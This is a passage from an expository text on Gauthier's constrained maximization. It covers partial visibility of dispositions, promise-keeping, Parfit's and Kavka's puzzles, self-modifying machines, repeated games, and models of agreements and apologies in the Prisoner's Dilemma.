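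The reference to a fair bargain can also cause trouble. Suppose T is 5 and the other payoffs stay the same. Tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom is worth (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 to each player, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Mintoff, citing work by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, notes that a reasonable bargaining procedure would select the coin toss. Two constrained maximizers without a coin that both can see cannot carry out that bargain, and if 2 does not count as close enough to 2.5, the definition gives them no reason to settle for mutual cooperation. The standard payoffs avoid this problem because the coin toss is worth only 1.5.

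Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, uses a three-player case to attack the argument for transparent players. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, Level is a straightforward maximizer, and all three know this. Row and Column get 3 each if they cooperate while Level defects, and 2 each if all three defect. Either of them would get 1 by cooperating alone. Row and Column therefore cooperate to get 3 rather than 2, even though they know Level is taking advantage of them.

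If Row became a straightforward maximizer, Column would expect only 1 from cooperating and would defect as well, leaving Row with 2 instead of 3. Constrained maximization is therefore the better disposition for Row, and by the same reasoning for Column. It is worse for Level, who gets more by defecting whatever the others do, and the others still cooperate if Level defects. Gauthier had argued that if cooperators fail to shut out straightforward maximizers, cooperation breaks down and leaves no benefits to share. Sobel's example shows that this is false with more than two players, and that the best disposition can differ between players in the same game.

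### What changes when dispositions are only partly visible

People and most machines are at best translucent, so constrained maximizers will sometimes fail to recognize each other and will sometimes cooperate with a straightforward maximizer by mistake. In an early version of the argument (1975), Gauthier held that any chance at all of making and keeping an agreement was enough for the constrained maximizer to do better. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by requiring the chance to be large enough to make up for the times when the constrained maximizer is exploited.

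*Morals by Agreement* contains the calculation. Gauthier sets T at 1 and S at 0, and calls the payoff from mutual defection *u*′ and the payoff from mutual cooperation *u*″. Three probabilities matter:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer fails to detect it and gets exploited.
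- *r* is again the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

In all other cases, both players defect and get *u*′. A constrained maximizer meets and recognizes one of its own kind with probability *rp*, which raises its payoff by *u*″ − *u*′. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* it gets exploited and loses *u*′. It can therefore expect

*u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.

A straightforward maximizer gets more than *u*′ only when it exploits someone, which happens with probability *rq* and adds 1 − *u*′. It can expect

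*u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*qu*′. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting a partner with the gain from cooperating with one. The second term grows as constrained maximizers become rarer, because each one then meets more potential exploiters and fewer potential partners.

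Dividing the standard payoffs by 3 puts them on Gauthier's scale, with *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3. The first term is then 2, the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, and their sum is 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest tolerable *q* if *p* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 25% | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 1% | 101 | 1% |

Suppose half the population consists of constrained maximizers, who cooperate in two-thirds of their meetings with each other and are exploited in one-fifth of their meetings with straightforward maximizers. Then *p*/*q* is (2/3)/(1/5), or 3.33, just over the required 3. In standard points, the constrained maximizers average 1.23 and the straightforward maximizers 1.20. If constrained maximizers were only a tenth of the population but just as good at telling the two types apart, they would average 0.89 and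 the straightforward maximizers 1.04.

So the argument works well in a population that already has many constrained maximizers, but badly for the first few. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, *p* has to be more than twice *q*, because exploiting a partner gains 2 points over mutual defection and cooperating gains only 1. In 2026, experimenters studied how visible actual machines are.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) explain cooperation through partial visibility, without assuming any special disposition. In their model, a player considering a switch to defection believes that the partner may notice, perhaps by sensing guilt. With the standard payoffs, if the partner notices with probability *v* and then defects too, but otherwise cooperates, switching is worth 3(1 − *v*) + *v* = 3 − 2*v*. Mutual cooperation is worth 2, so cooperating is better when *v* is above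 1/2. A straightforward maximizer with these beliefs would cooperate, but it would not be keeping a promise, and it would defect as soon as it thought it could do so unnoticed.

### When constrained maximizers exploit each other by accident

Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer recognizes another and cooperates, but the other mistakes it for a straightforward maximizer and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the argument by including this accidental exploitation and working out limits on the translucency parameters' values.

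A simple case shows how much this can matter. Let a constrained maximizer cooperate with probability *s* when it meets its own kind and with probability *t* when it meets a straightforward maximizer, and let each player judge the other independently. Gauthier's *p* is then *s*², because both have to get it right, and his *q* is *t*. With the standard payoffs, a player starts from 1 point, loses one by cooperating and gains two if its partner cooperates. A constrained maximizer therefore averages

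1 + 2*rs* − (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*t*) = 1 + *rs* − (1 − *r*)*t*,

and a straightforward maximizer averages 1 + 2*rt*. The constrained maximizer does better if *s*/*t* exceeds 1 + 1/*r*.

This is the same limit as before, but with *s* in place of *s*², so it is easier to meet. If *s* is 0.8, *t* is 0.25 and half the population is constrained, Gauthier's ratio is 2.56, which falls short of 3, while the corrected ratio is 3.2. Accidents help here because a constrained maximizer is as likely to be the exploiter as the victim, so it averages 1.5 from them, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Accidents would hurt if T + S were less than 2P.

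The example also shows why *p* and *q* cannot take just any values. A machine that requires stronger evidence before cooperating is exploited less often but also turns away more of its own kind. If a machine can't tell the two kinds apart, *s* equals *t*, and no share of constrained maximizers is large enough.

### Choosing a disposition when others are choosing too

Franssen mainly criticizes the fixed share *r*. On his analysis, Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single rational player entering a population of simple rule-followers. If two rational players must each choose a disposition, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

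The criticism draws on Gauthier's own distinction between parametric and strategic choices. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, illustrates it with Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. If Brian's attendance depends on whether his father needs him to deliver pizza, Jane's choice is parametric because her decision does not affect what Brian does, even if she doesn't know what that will be. If Brian wants to go only if Jane does, the choice is strategic because each has to work out what the other expects. Gauthier held that simple maximizing succeeds in parametric choices but fails in strategic ones. Mintoff objects that Gauthier then treats the choice between dispositions as parametric, although the same players are making it about the same game. Sobel likewise asks what happens if a player thinks that other people's dispositions may depend on its own.

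Gauthier called the choice of a disposition a heuristic device. He was concerned with which disposition is most advantageous to have, whether or not anyone ever chooses one. Mintoff doubts that this is enough, since working out which disposition is most advantageous still requires an assumption about which dispositions the others have.

Two designers who each build one machine face this problem directly. Using *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/5 again, the first designer's machine can expect these payoffs:

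| | Other machine is a constrained maximizer | Other machine is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | 1 + *p* = 1.67 | 1 − *q* = 0.80 |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 1 + 2*q* = 1.40 | 1.00 |

Each designer does best by matching the other's choice. Two constrained maximizers are in equilibrium, and so are two straightforward ones, although both designers prefer the first result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each be sure of a hare alone. Once the machines can recognize each other, defection is no longer always the best choice, and the problem becomes one of trust between their designers. The constrained maximizer can still do worse unless *q* is zero.

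How much this criticism matters depends on when the designer has to choose. A designer who enters a tournament after all the other programs are finished faces a fixed population of rule-followers, so Gauthier's argument applies unchanged. Designers who choose at the same time have to estimate *r* from what they think the others will do. With the numbers in the table, building a constrained maximizer gives a higher expected payoff only if the chance that the other designer builds one too is above 3/7, or about 43%. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* adds that besides being good at detecting dispositions, each player must know how good the other is, know that the other knows this, and so on.

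## Whether it is rational to keep the promise when the time comes

Once its partner has cooperated, a promise-keeping machine would get one more point by breaking its promise. Philosophers disagree about whether the machine then has any reason to keep the promise. The disagreement is easiest to follow in a game where one player moves before the other.

### The farmers' game

Hume's two farmers come from *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Suppose Column's corn is ripe today and Row's will be ripe tomorrow. Row must then decide whether to help before Column does. Neither cares about the other, and both know it. With the standard payoffs, the game can end in four ways:

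| Row, today | Column, tomorrow | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 2 | 2 |
| helps | stays home | 0 | 3 |
| stays home | helps | 3 | 0 |
| stays home | stays home | 1 | 1 |

Column gets one more point by staying home, whether or not Row has helped. Row can foresee this, so Row stays home too, and each gets 1 point.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also presents this game as a choice between complete plans. Column can plan to help regardless, stay home regardless, copy Row, or do the opposite. If Row knew that Column would copy, Row would help. But if Row is going to help, Column does better by staying home, so in the only equilibrium nobody helps. To get Row's help, Column needs to make a believable promise to copy Row.

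Hume thought that people invented promises for this purpose. Someone who says "I promise" accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks his promise. This gives Column a reason to return the help only if there will be more harvests. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, removes that reason by making Column a farmer who is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida. He also assumes that Row is a good judge of sincerity and Column a poor deceiver, so that only a sincere promise will get Row to help.

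A straightforward maximizer that understands itself cannot make such a promise, because it knows it would not keep it. So if keeping the promise is irrational, a rational Column cannot sincerely make it and has to harvest alone.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Gauthier's best-known argument for keeping the promise has three steps:

1. It is rational to adopt a disposition to keep such promises, because having it pays.
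2. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational to keep the promise when the time comes.

Premise 1 holds only if partners can recognize the disposition well enough. Premise 2 is more controversial. On the standard view, an act is rational if it has the best expected consequences from that moment on, and the disposition that produced it is irrelevant.

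Gauthier replies that how a player deliberates affects which acts are open to it, as well as which it picks. If Column judges every act separately, it cannot sincerely promise anything and ends up with 1 point, whereas if it chooses whole courses of action and sticks to them, it can promise, get help, return it and end up with 2. Column would get 3 by promising sincerely and then staying home, but it cannot plan to do that, because promising sincerely includes intending to help. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to deliberate about whole courses of action, and therefore rational to perform the acts chosen that way.

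In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are rewarded for intending to do something, whether or not you do it. A rich scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By morning you either have the money or you don't, so drinking can only make you ill. Kavka concludes that drinking could not be rational. But if you know this at midnight, you can't form the intention and won't get the money.

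Gauthier says you should drink. He points out that you would gladly spend the night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the scholar. Making up your mind to drink is less trouble. However, this only shows that the ability to bind yourself would be useful. It doesn't give someone who is free to leave the toxin in the glass a reason to drink it.

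### Dispositions that are useful to have and bad to act on

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacks premise 2 with a story about two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim had good reason to adopt the disposition, so premise 2 implies that it is rational to refuse and die.

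Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later held that it is rational for someone to act on a disposition only if he still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. Parfit changes the story so that the disposition has already saved the victim's life once, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Under the revised rule, it is still rational for the victim to refuse the coconut, because the past benefit outweighs the present harm.

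A stricter rule would allow people to act on a disposition only while having it benefits them. The victim could then hand over the coconut. But Column could also stay home after Row has helped, because by then the disposition has brought Column all the benefit it ever will. Parfit argues that Gauthier therefore cannot use the stricter rule to defend promise-keeping.

In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. So Parfit adds that the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, burning the manuscripts does only harm, yet premise 2 still implies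 that it is rational. Parfit thinks the burning is merely a side effect of a useful disposition.

These cases show that premise 2 is false as a general rule, but the comparison with promises is imperfect. Row helps because Column will return the help, whereas the robber leaves for some reason other than that the man will burn his manuscripts. A narrower rule might therefore still cover promises.

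Gauthier proposes one such rule in *Assure and Threaten*. He argues that it is rational to keep a commitment if keeping it leaves you better off than if you had never made it. Under this rule, Column should return the help, because a payoff of 2 is better than 1. You should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But carrying out a failed threat usually leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat, so Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still allowed threats that belong to a policy with enough other benefits.

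### Dropping the disposition after the partner has cooperated

In *Preference's Progress*, Duncan MacIntosh (1991) thinks that Gauthier's argument fails even if premise 2 is true. In his account, the players first adopt their dispositions, then assess each other, and only then choose their moves. Before Row has decided, Column's disposition can get Row to help. Afterwards, its only effect is that Column loses a point. Column would now do better with a disposition to defect, so premise 2 itself implies that Column should adopt that disposition and act on it. Row can foresee this and will not help.

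Gauthier could answer that Column should adopt a disposition that it cannot drop. MacIntosh agrees that two players with such dispositions would cooperate and do well. But he thinks their dispositions would force them to cooperate without making cooperation rational.

Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, objects that nothing unexpected has happened between the promise and the moment for keeping it. He finds it perverse to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one when that situation arises. Column adopted its policy for exactly the case in which Row has helped. This is a good reply if the right policy is the one that looks best before Row decides. But MacIntosh reassesses policies at each step, counting only the effects they can still have. Dean and MacIntosh agree about Column's payoffs at both times, so calculation won't settle which assessment should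 count.

### Resolute choice, revised preferences and team reasoning

Edward McClennen defends Dean's side with an idea he calls resolute choice. A resolute player adopts the best plan it can carry out, then prefers to follow that plan when the time comes. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, he describes this as coordinating with one's own future selves. Column's later self returns the help because doing so completes a plan worth 2, and Column would have had only 1 without the plan.

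McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, thinks it may be misleading to call such a player constrained, because it always takes the action it most prefers, though its preferences among actions depend on the plan it has adopted as well as on the outcomes. He acknowledges that most theorists regard preferences that change with context as irrational, but replies that such preferences are sometimes useful and therefore rational. Parfit would be unlikely to accept this inference, since he objects that useful dispositions can lead to irrational acts.

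MacIntosh's own solution is a change of preferences, which he had already found in Gauthier's writing. On his account, it is rational to keep one's current preferences only if having different ones would not satisfy the current ones better. Column wants as many points as possible and will get more if it comes to want to return help, so it should acquire that want.

Changing Column's preferences avoids MacIntosh's objection to Gauthier that a Column still caring only about points has a reason to drop its disposition after Row has helped. If Column now prefers returning the help, it has no such reason, because dropping that preference would make it do something it now likes less.

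Not all new preferences would work, however. MacIntosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects two suggestions by the economist Amartya Sen. Someone who prefers to cooperate whatever the other player does is easy to exploit. Someone who likes mutual cooperation best will cooperate after seeing his partner do so, but may not when neither player can see the other's move. Suppose such a player values mutual cooperation at 40, defecting alone at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If he thinks his partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both moves have an expected value of 25 for him. MacIntosh therefore adds a preference for the act of cooperating with suitable partners. He admits that it is unclear how far people can control their preferences.

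In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden reads constrained maximization as a form of team reasoning, in which players ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" His example is two footballers on the same team who cannot communicate. One has to pass the ball left or right while the other runs to meet it. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Right seems obviously correct, but each player has a reason to choose it only if he expects the other to. If they reason as a team, they can pick the best pair of moves and each do his part.

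Gauthier's constrained maximizer likewise does its part in a joint plan. Other versions of team reasoning give the team a common goal, but in Gauthier's version the players keep their own goals and follow the plan they would have agreed on. Column therefore does its part in the agreement, which is to return the help.

But a footballer who goes left alone gains nothing, whereas Column gains a point by staying home. Team reasoning describes how a promise-keeper could think, but it gives a Column that asks "What should I do now?" no reason to ask a different question. Sugden defends constrained maximization on practical grounds. Adopting the disposition is good advice for each person if enough others share it and people can recognize it well enough, and everyone is better off if everyone follows it.

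### When a designer installs the disposition

The designer of a machine wants to know which machine will earn the most, which is a different question from what the machine has reason to do after its partner has cooperated. *Desirable dispositions and rational actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes someone who switched from asking which decision earns the most at the time to asking which decision theory earns the most. The post attributes the second approach to Gauthier.

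If Row can see how Column works, a promise-keeping machine in Column's place gets 2 and a straightforward maximizer gets 1. Parfit can accept this result, because he agrees that a self-interested player should acquire a promise-keeping disposition if it can. He denies only that every act the disposition leads to must be rational. The designer doesn't need premise 2. MacIntosh's complaint that a permanent disposition merely forces its owner to cooperate doesn't matter to the designer either, because a move earns the same points whether or not it is forced.

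The dispute still matters for a machine that chooses its moves by working out what it has most reason to do. If it reasons as Kavka does about the toxin, it will break its promise, and a partner that knows this won't cooperate. The designer must then change how the machine deliberates or what it prefers, or keep it from making the decision.

The designer may also want a machine to keep promises that Gauthier would let it break. Gauthier gives an example with different payoffs. If nobody helps, Row gets 9 and Column gets 5. If only Row helps, Row gets 0. If both help, Row gets 10, while Column gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Column learns which only after Row has helped.

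If Column promises to help only if it turns out lucky, Row can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping. That is less than the 9 it gets by staying home, so Row stays home and Column gets 5. If Column promises to help whatever happens, Row helps and Column can expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. But when Column is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves it with 0 instead of 5, so under Gauthier's rule it should break the promise. Gauthier replies that the rule can apply to a whole policy of making such promises. Even if there is only one promise, the designer still does better with a machine that keeps it unconditionally.

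### Machines that can rewrite themselves

So far the designer has fixed the machine's rule for good. MacIntosh's objection becomes a practical problem if the machine can rewrite itself. Suppose Column has a promise-keeping rule but judges changes to its program by the points it will earn from then on. Once Row has helped, Column will delete the rule because doing so raises its payoff from 2 to 3. If Row can foresee this, Row won't help, and Column will get only 1.

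The ability to rewrite itself can also help a machine make promises. A straightforward maximizer that can change its program while Row is watching will turn itself into a promise-keeper before Row decides, because that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. It then has to be unable, or unwilling, to change back.

Suppose Row assigns probability *w* to Column deleting its rule in time to stay home. Helping is worth 2(1 − *w*) to Row and staying home is worth 1, so Row helps if *w* is below 1/2. If Row is right about *w*, Column averages 2(1 − *w*) + 3*w* = 2 + *w* when Row helps. A designer who cares only about points would therefore like Column to be slightly unreliable, as long as Row still helps. But a machine that can always delete the rule, and does so whenever that earns more points, has a *w* of 1.

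One solution is to lock the rule, and another, MacIntosh's, is to make the machine unwilling to change. A Column that prefers returning help will leave that preference alone if it also uses the preference to judge changes to its own program. This works only if the machine cannot change the standard it uses to judge changes.

A lock also stops the machine from dropping a promise that has become disastrous, leaving it in the position of Parfit's victim with the coconut. The designer could write exceptions into the promise, but in Gauthier's harvest example a promise with an exception for bad luck was not enough to get Row to help. Row also needs to know what Column can change, because Row learns little about what Column will do from reading a rule that Column can secretly replace afterwards.

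## Promise-keepers and reciprocators in the same repeated game

A promise-keeping machine differs most clearly from a straightforward maximizer in the last round of a repeated game, when defection can no longer be punished in a later round. The maximizer then defects, while the promise-keeper still cooperates. If both players know which round is the last, this difference can affect every earlier round.

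### Reasoning back from the last round

Two straightforward maximizers that know they will play exactly ten rounds defect in all of them. Round ten is in effect a single game, so both defect in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player scores 10 points, instead of the 20 each would have scored if both had always cooperated.

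Two unconditional defectors are in Nash equilibrium here, but so are some odder pairs, because that test depends only on the moves the players actually make. For example, a machine might defect until it has cooperated twice, and cooperate after that. It never starts cooperating, so it does as well against an unconditional defector as another unconditional defector would. In 1975 Reinhard Selten defended a stricter test, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the two strategies must remain best replies to each other from any point the game could reach. When the last round is known, only a pair of unconditional defectors passes this test.

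People rarely play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a long game of known length much like one of unknown length, except in the final few rounds. The departure from backward induction is starker in the centipede game, in which two players take turns removing one or two bills from a pile of 100 one-dollar bills until somebody takes two or the pile runs out. If both always take one, each gets $50. By backward induction the first player should take $2 immediately, ending the game with $98 still in the pile, but real players seldom do.

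One explanation is that the argument requires each player to be certain how the other will reason. Suppose Row thinks Column plays tit for tat with probability *x* and otherwise always defects. If Row always defects, it gets 12 points against tit for tat and 10 against the defector. If Row plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects, it gets 21 against tit for tat and 9 against the defector. The second plan is better if *x* is above 1/10, or above 1/*n* in a game of *n* rounds. In a hundred-round game, Row therefore has reason to start by cooperating if it thinks there is just over a 1% chance that Column plays tit for tat. Even if Row is certain that Column doesn't, it may have reason to cooperate if it thinks Column might believe Row is unsure.

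Some philosophers conclude that the assumptions behind backward induction are self-defeating. A rational player could make its partner doubt its rationality by cooperating early, and both might then cooperate for most of the game. But two straightforward maximizers that could read each other's programs would have no such doubts, so backward induction may describe some machines better than it describes people.

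Hiding the exact length of the game may not help either. Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, observed that the argument needs only an upper limit that both players know. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and lives less than a thousand years will deal with a given customer fewer than a trillion times, so the two could reason back from the trillionth sale. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, a known upper limit does not fit the usual model of a game of unknown length, in which there is always some chance of another round. If the players knew the chance of continuing after every round, and it eventually fell to zero, they would know exactly which round was the last possible one, but real shopkeepers and customers don't know anything so precise.

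### Four machines over ten rounds

A machine with a fixed rule does not have to reason backwards at all. Besides tit for tat and the unconditional defector, consider two such machines:

- The promise-keeper has promised to cooperate in all ten rounds if its partner does. If its partner breaks faith by defecting, it defects for the rest of the game.
- The late defector plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth.

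If all four see only past moves, they score as follows. Each cell gives the total for the machine on the left.

| | Against promise-keeper | Against tit for tat | Against late defector | Against unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise-keeper** | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| **Tit for tat** | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| **Late defector** | 21 | 21 | 19 | 9 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

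The promise-keeper and tit for tat get the same scores because they make the same moves against all four partners. Tit for tat cooperates in round ten because its rule ignores the round number, while the promise-keeper cooperates because it promised to. Their moves would differ only against a partner that defected and then went back to cooperating, since tit for tat would cooperate again and the promise-keeper would not.

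The late defector is a bigger problem for promise-keepers and reciprocators than the unconditional defector is. In a field of only tit for tat and unconditional defectors, tit for tat has the higher average score as long as it makes up more than a ninth of the field. The late defector never scores less than a promise-keeper and usually scores a point more, so a designer whose machine will be judged only by its moves should prefer a late defector to a promise-keeper.

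But another designer can build a machine that defects in the last two rounds. It scores 20 points against a late defector, while another late defector would score only 19. Once everybody has copied it, they get 18 each. Each time a designer makes a machine start defecting one round earlier, that machine gains a point, but once the others copy it, everyone's score is a point lower than before the change. After ten steps, all the machines are unconditional defectors with 10 points each. The designers have repeated the backward induction, although none of their machines reasoned.

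### Refusing a late defector or matching its last move

If the promise-keeper can see its partner's design before round one, it still cooperates with other promise-keepers and with tit for tat. But it can choose how to treat a late defector, because it promised to cooperate only with partners that would do the same.

The promise-keeper can refuse to cooperate from the start. The late defector then cooperates in round one and copies the promise-keeper's defections after that, so the promise-keeper gets 3 + 9 = 12 points and the late defector gets 9. Or the promise-keeper can cooperate for nine rounds and defect only in the last, when the late defector also defects, in which case both get 19.

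A straightforward maximizer would instead start defecting in round nine, getting 20 points and leaving the late defector with 17. But if both machines could read each other and tried to defect first, each would defect earlier and earlier until both defected from round one. Matching avoids this because the promise-keeper never defects before its partner.

A promise-keeper scores 7 points less by refusing than by matching, so refusing makes sense only if it discourages people from building late defectors. If every partner is a promise-keeper that can see designs perfectly, both policies discourage this. A designer gets 20 points by building another promise-keeper, but would get only 19 with a late defector under matching and 9 under refusal.

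The policies differ more when detection is unreliable. Suppose a promise-keeper recognizes a late defector with probability *v* and otherwise cooperates to the end. The late defector then expects 21 − 2*v* points under matching and 21 − 12*v* under refusal. Matching makes late defection unprofitable only if *v* is above 1/2, but refusal does so whenever *v* is above 1/12.

However, this assumes that nearly all partners are promise-keepers. When late defectors are common, a promise-keeper that refuses them keeps losing 7 points, while the late defectors get 19 from each other. The table below shows the share of the population that promise-keepers must exceed to outscore late defectors, if promise-keepers never mistake one another for late defectors.

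| Chance of recognizing a late defector | Share needed under matching | Share needed under refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 39% |
| 75% | 33% | 41% |
| 50% | impossible | 44% |
| 25% | impossible | 56% |

Refusal is also worse when a promise-keeper makes a false accusation. If it wrongly refuses another promise-keeper, they get 12 and 9 instead of 20 each. If it defects in the last round to match a defection the other never planned, they get 21 and 18. Matching is therefore better for a machine that can read designs well, particularly if it is one of the first promise-keepers. Refusal is better when detection is poor, but only if promise-keepers are already common and seldom accuse each other.

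Under Gauthier's later rule, a promise-keeper that considered each late defector separately would have no reason to refuse it, because refusing would leave the promise-keeper worse off than if it had no policy of refusal. The promise-keeper would have to justify refusal as part of a policy that prevents enough late defection elsewhere.

### Agreements with compensation

Players who can't see each other's designs can sometimes penalize defection instead. Suppose they agree before round one that whoever defects against a cooperating partner must give that partner δ points. A late defector then gets 21 − δ from a promise-keeper, which is less than 20 if δ is above 1. Cooperation becomes the better move in round ten whatever the partner does, so backward induction leads to cooperation in every round.

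Somebody has to arrange such an agreement, which may be costly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013), in *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, studied whether it is worth the cost in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Their proposer offers a deal before the game, pays ε if the partner accepts, and then cooperates. If the partner refuses, they don't play. Besides proposers and the two unconditional players, the model has two kinds of player that take advantage of proposers:

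- False promisers accept the deal and then defect.
- Free-riders accept and keep the deal but never propose one, and they defect when nobody else does.

The model's payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, which are the standard payoffs minus one, and players who did not play got 0. Adding the point back gives these scores for ε = 0.25 and δ = 4:

| | Proposer | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | False promiser | Free-rider |
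|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **False promiser** | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Free-rider** | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two proposers get 1.875 points each because each is equally likely to give up points for the deal. A false promiser gains 3 points by exploiting a proposer but then owes 4.

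Han and colleagues asked when proposers would average more than each kind of defector or free-rider in a population split evenly between the two. With the standard payoffs, the conditions are

ε < 2/3 and δ > 1 + 3ε/4.

Free-riders limit how much a proposal can cost, because they get the same benefits from a deal as proposers without paying for it. False promisers determine the minimum compensation, which must be above about 1.19 if a proposal costs 0.25. If breakers pay only some of the time, the average payment must exceed this minimum, so a compensation of 4 would still work if proposers collected it in just over 30% of cases.

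In simulations, 100 players tended to copy those who scored better, and occasionally one switched type at random. With the values in the table, the population consisted entirely of proposers most of the time. Unconditional cooperators, who avoid the cost of proposing, sometimes displaced them, and defectors then exploited the cooperators until proposers returned. Raising the compensation far above its threshold made little difference, but when ε exceeded 2/3, free-riders took over and defectors followed.

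If proposers insist on sharing the cost and refuse to play with anyone who won't, the conditions relax to ε < 2 and δ > 1 + ε/4. Han and colleagues also compared agreements with punishment that nobody had consented to beforehand. At a cost of about 0.05, a punisher had to take about 14 points from a defector to reach the level of cooperation that agreements achieved with much smaller penalties. But when arranging an agreement was costly, punishment worked better because it also penalized free-riders.

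These agreements do not require promise-keeping machines. The free-rider behaves as a straightforward maximizer would. It accepts the deal because 2 is better than 1, and keeps it because 2 is better than 3 − δ. In this model, players do not need trustworthy partners if they have somebody to enforce payment.

Free-riders can sometimes help cooperation evolve. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017) allowed several types to coexist and considered proposers who give up ε of their payoff before they know whether the partner will accept. In a population of defectors, a proposer gets 1 − ε and everybody else gets 1, so proposers cannot establish themselves. Free-riders can, because they behave like defectors as long as nobody proposes anything. With the standard payoffs, proposing becomes advantageous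 once the share of free-riders is above ε. If ε is 0.25, the population can then settle at three-quarters proposers and one-quarter free-riders. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues removed the free-riders, defectors took over.

When proposers paid only after the partner accepted, they did not need free-riders, and free-riders slightly reduced cooperation. They also reduced cooperation in most of the repeated games, where proposers pay only once for many rounds and can more easily do without free-riders.

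### Apologising for a mistake

In a long game, even a sincere promise-keeper may defect by accident. If that ends the agreement, both players lose the benefit of cooperating in the remaining rounds. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) first looked at what players should do after such a breach in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*. Their games lasted ten rounds on average, but players did not know which round would be the last. The most successful proposers cooperated until somebody broke the agreement and then defected for the rest of the game, as the promise-keeper does in the ten-round example. They did better than proposers who went back to tit for tat or stopped playing.

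This made agreements worth keeping, but accidental defections still ended many of them. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore let a player apologise by giving its partner γ points, after which the partner forgave it and the agreement continued. If γ is 2, a player that defects by accident and apologises gets 3 − 2 = 1 point in that round, and its partner gets 0 + 2 = 2. The partner has lost nothing, and both can cooperate in the next round.

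Small apologies are easy to abuse. A machine that defects and apologises in every round gets 3 − γ each time. If γ is below 1, this is more than the 2 it would get by cooperating. In the simulations, such players took over when γ was that low, and there was less cooperation than if nobody could apologise. Apologising worked best when γ was between the cost of cooperating (1) and the compensation for a broken agreement (4). With a 10% error rate, apologisers remained dominant until γ reached about 7. When players could set their own terms, those who demanded larger apologies than they offered would never forgive each other, and they did badly.

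Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, tested whether apologies could work without an agreement behind them. Their main player proposes long-term cooperation, cooperates, and apologises for accidental defections. A partner that defects without apologising must pay compensation, and the relationship ends. If the game continues with probability *d* after each round and moves go wrong with probability α, the standard payoffs give these conditions for such a player to do better than unconditional defectors and serial apologisers respectively:

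ε < 2(1 − 2α)/(1 − *d*) and γ > 1 + 3ε(1 − *d*)/(4(1 − 2α)).

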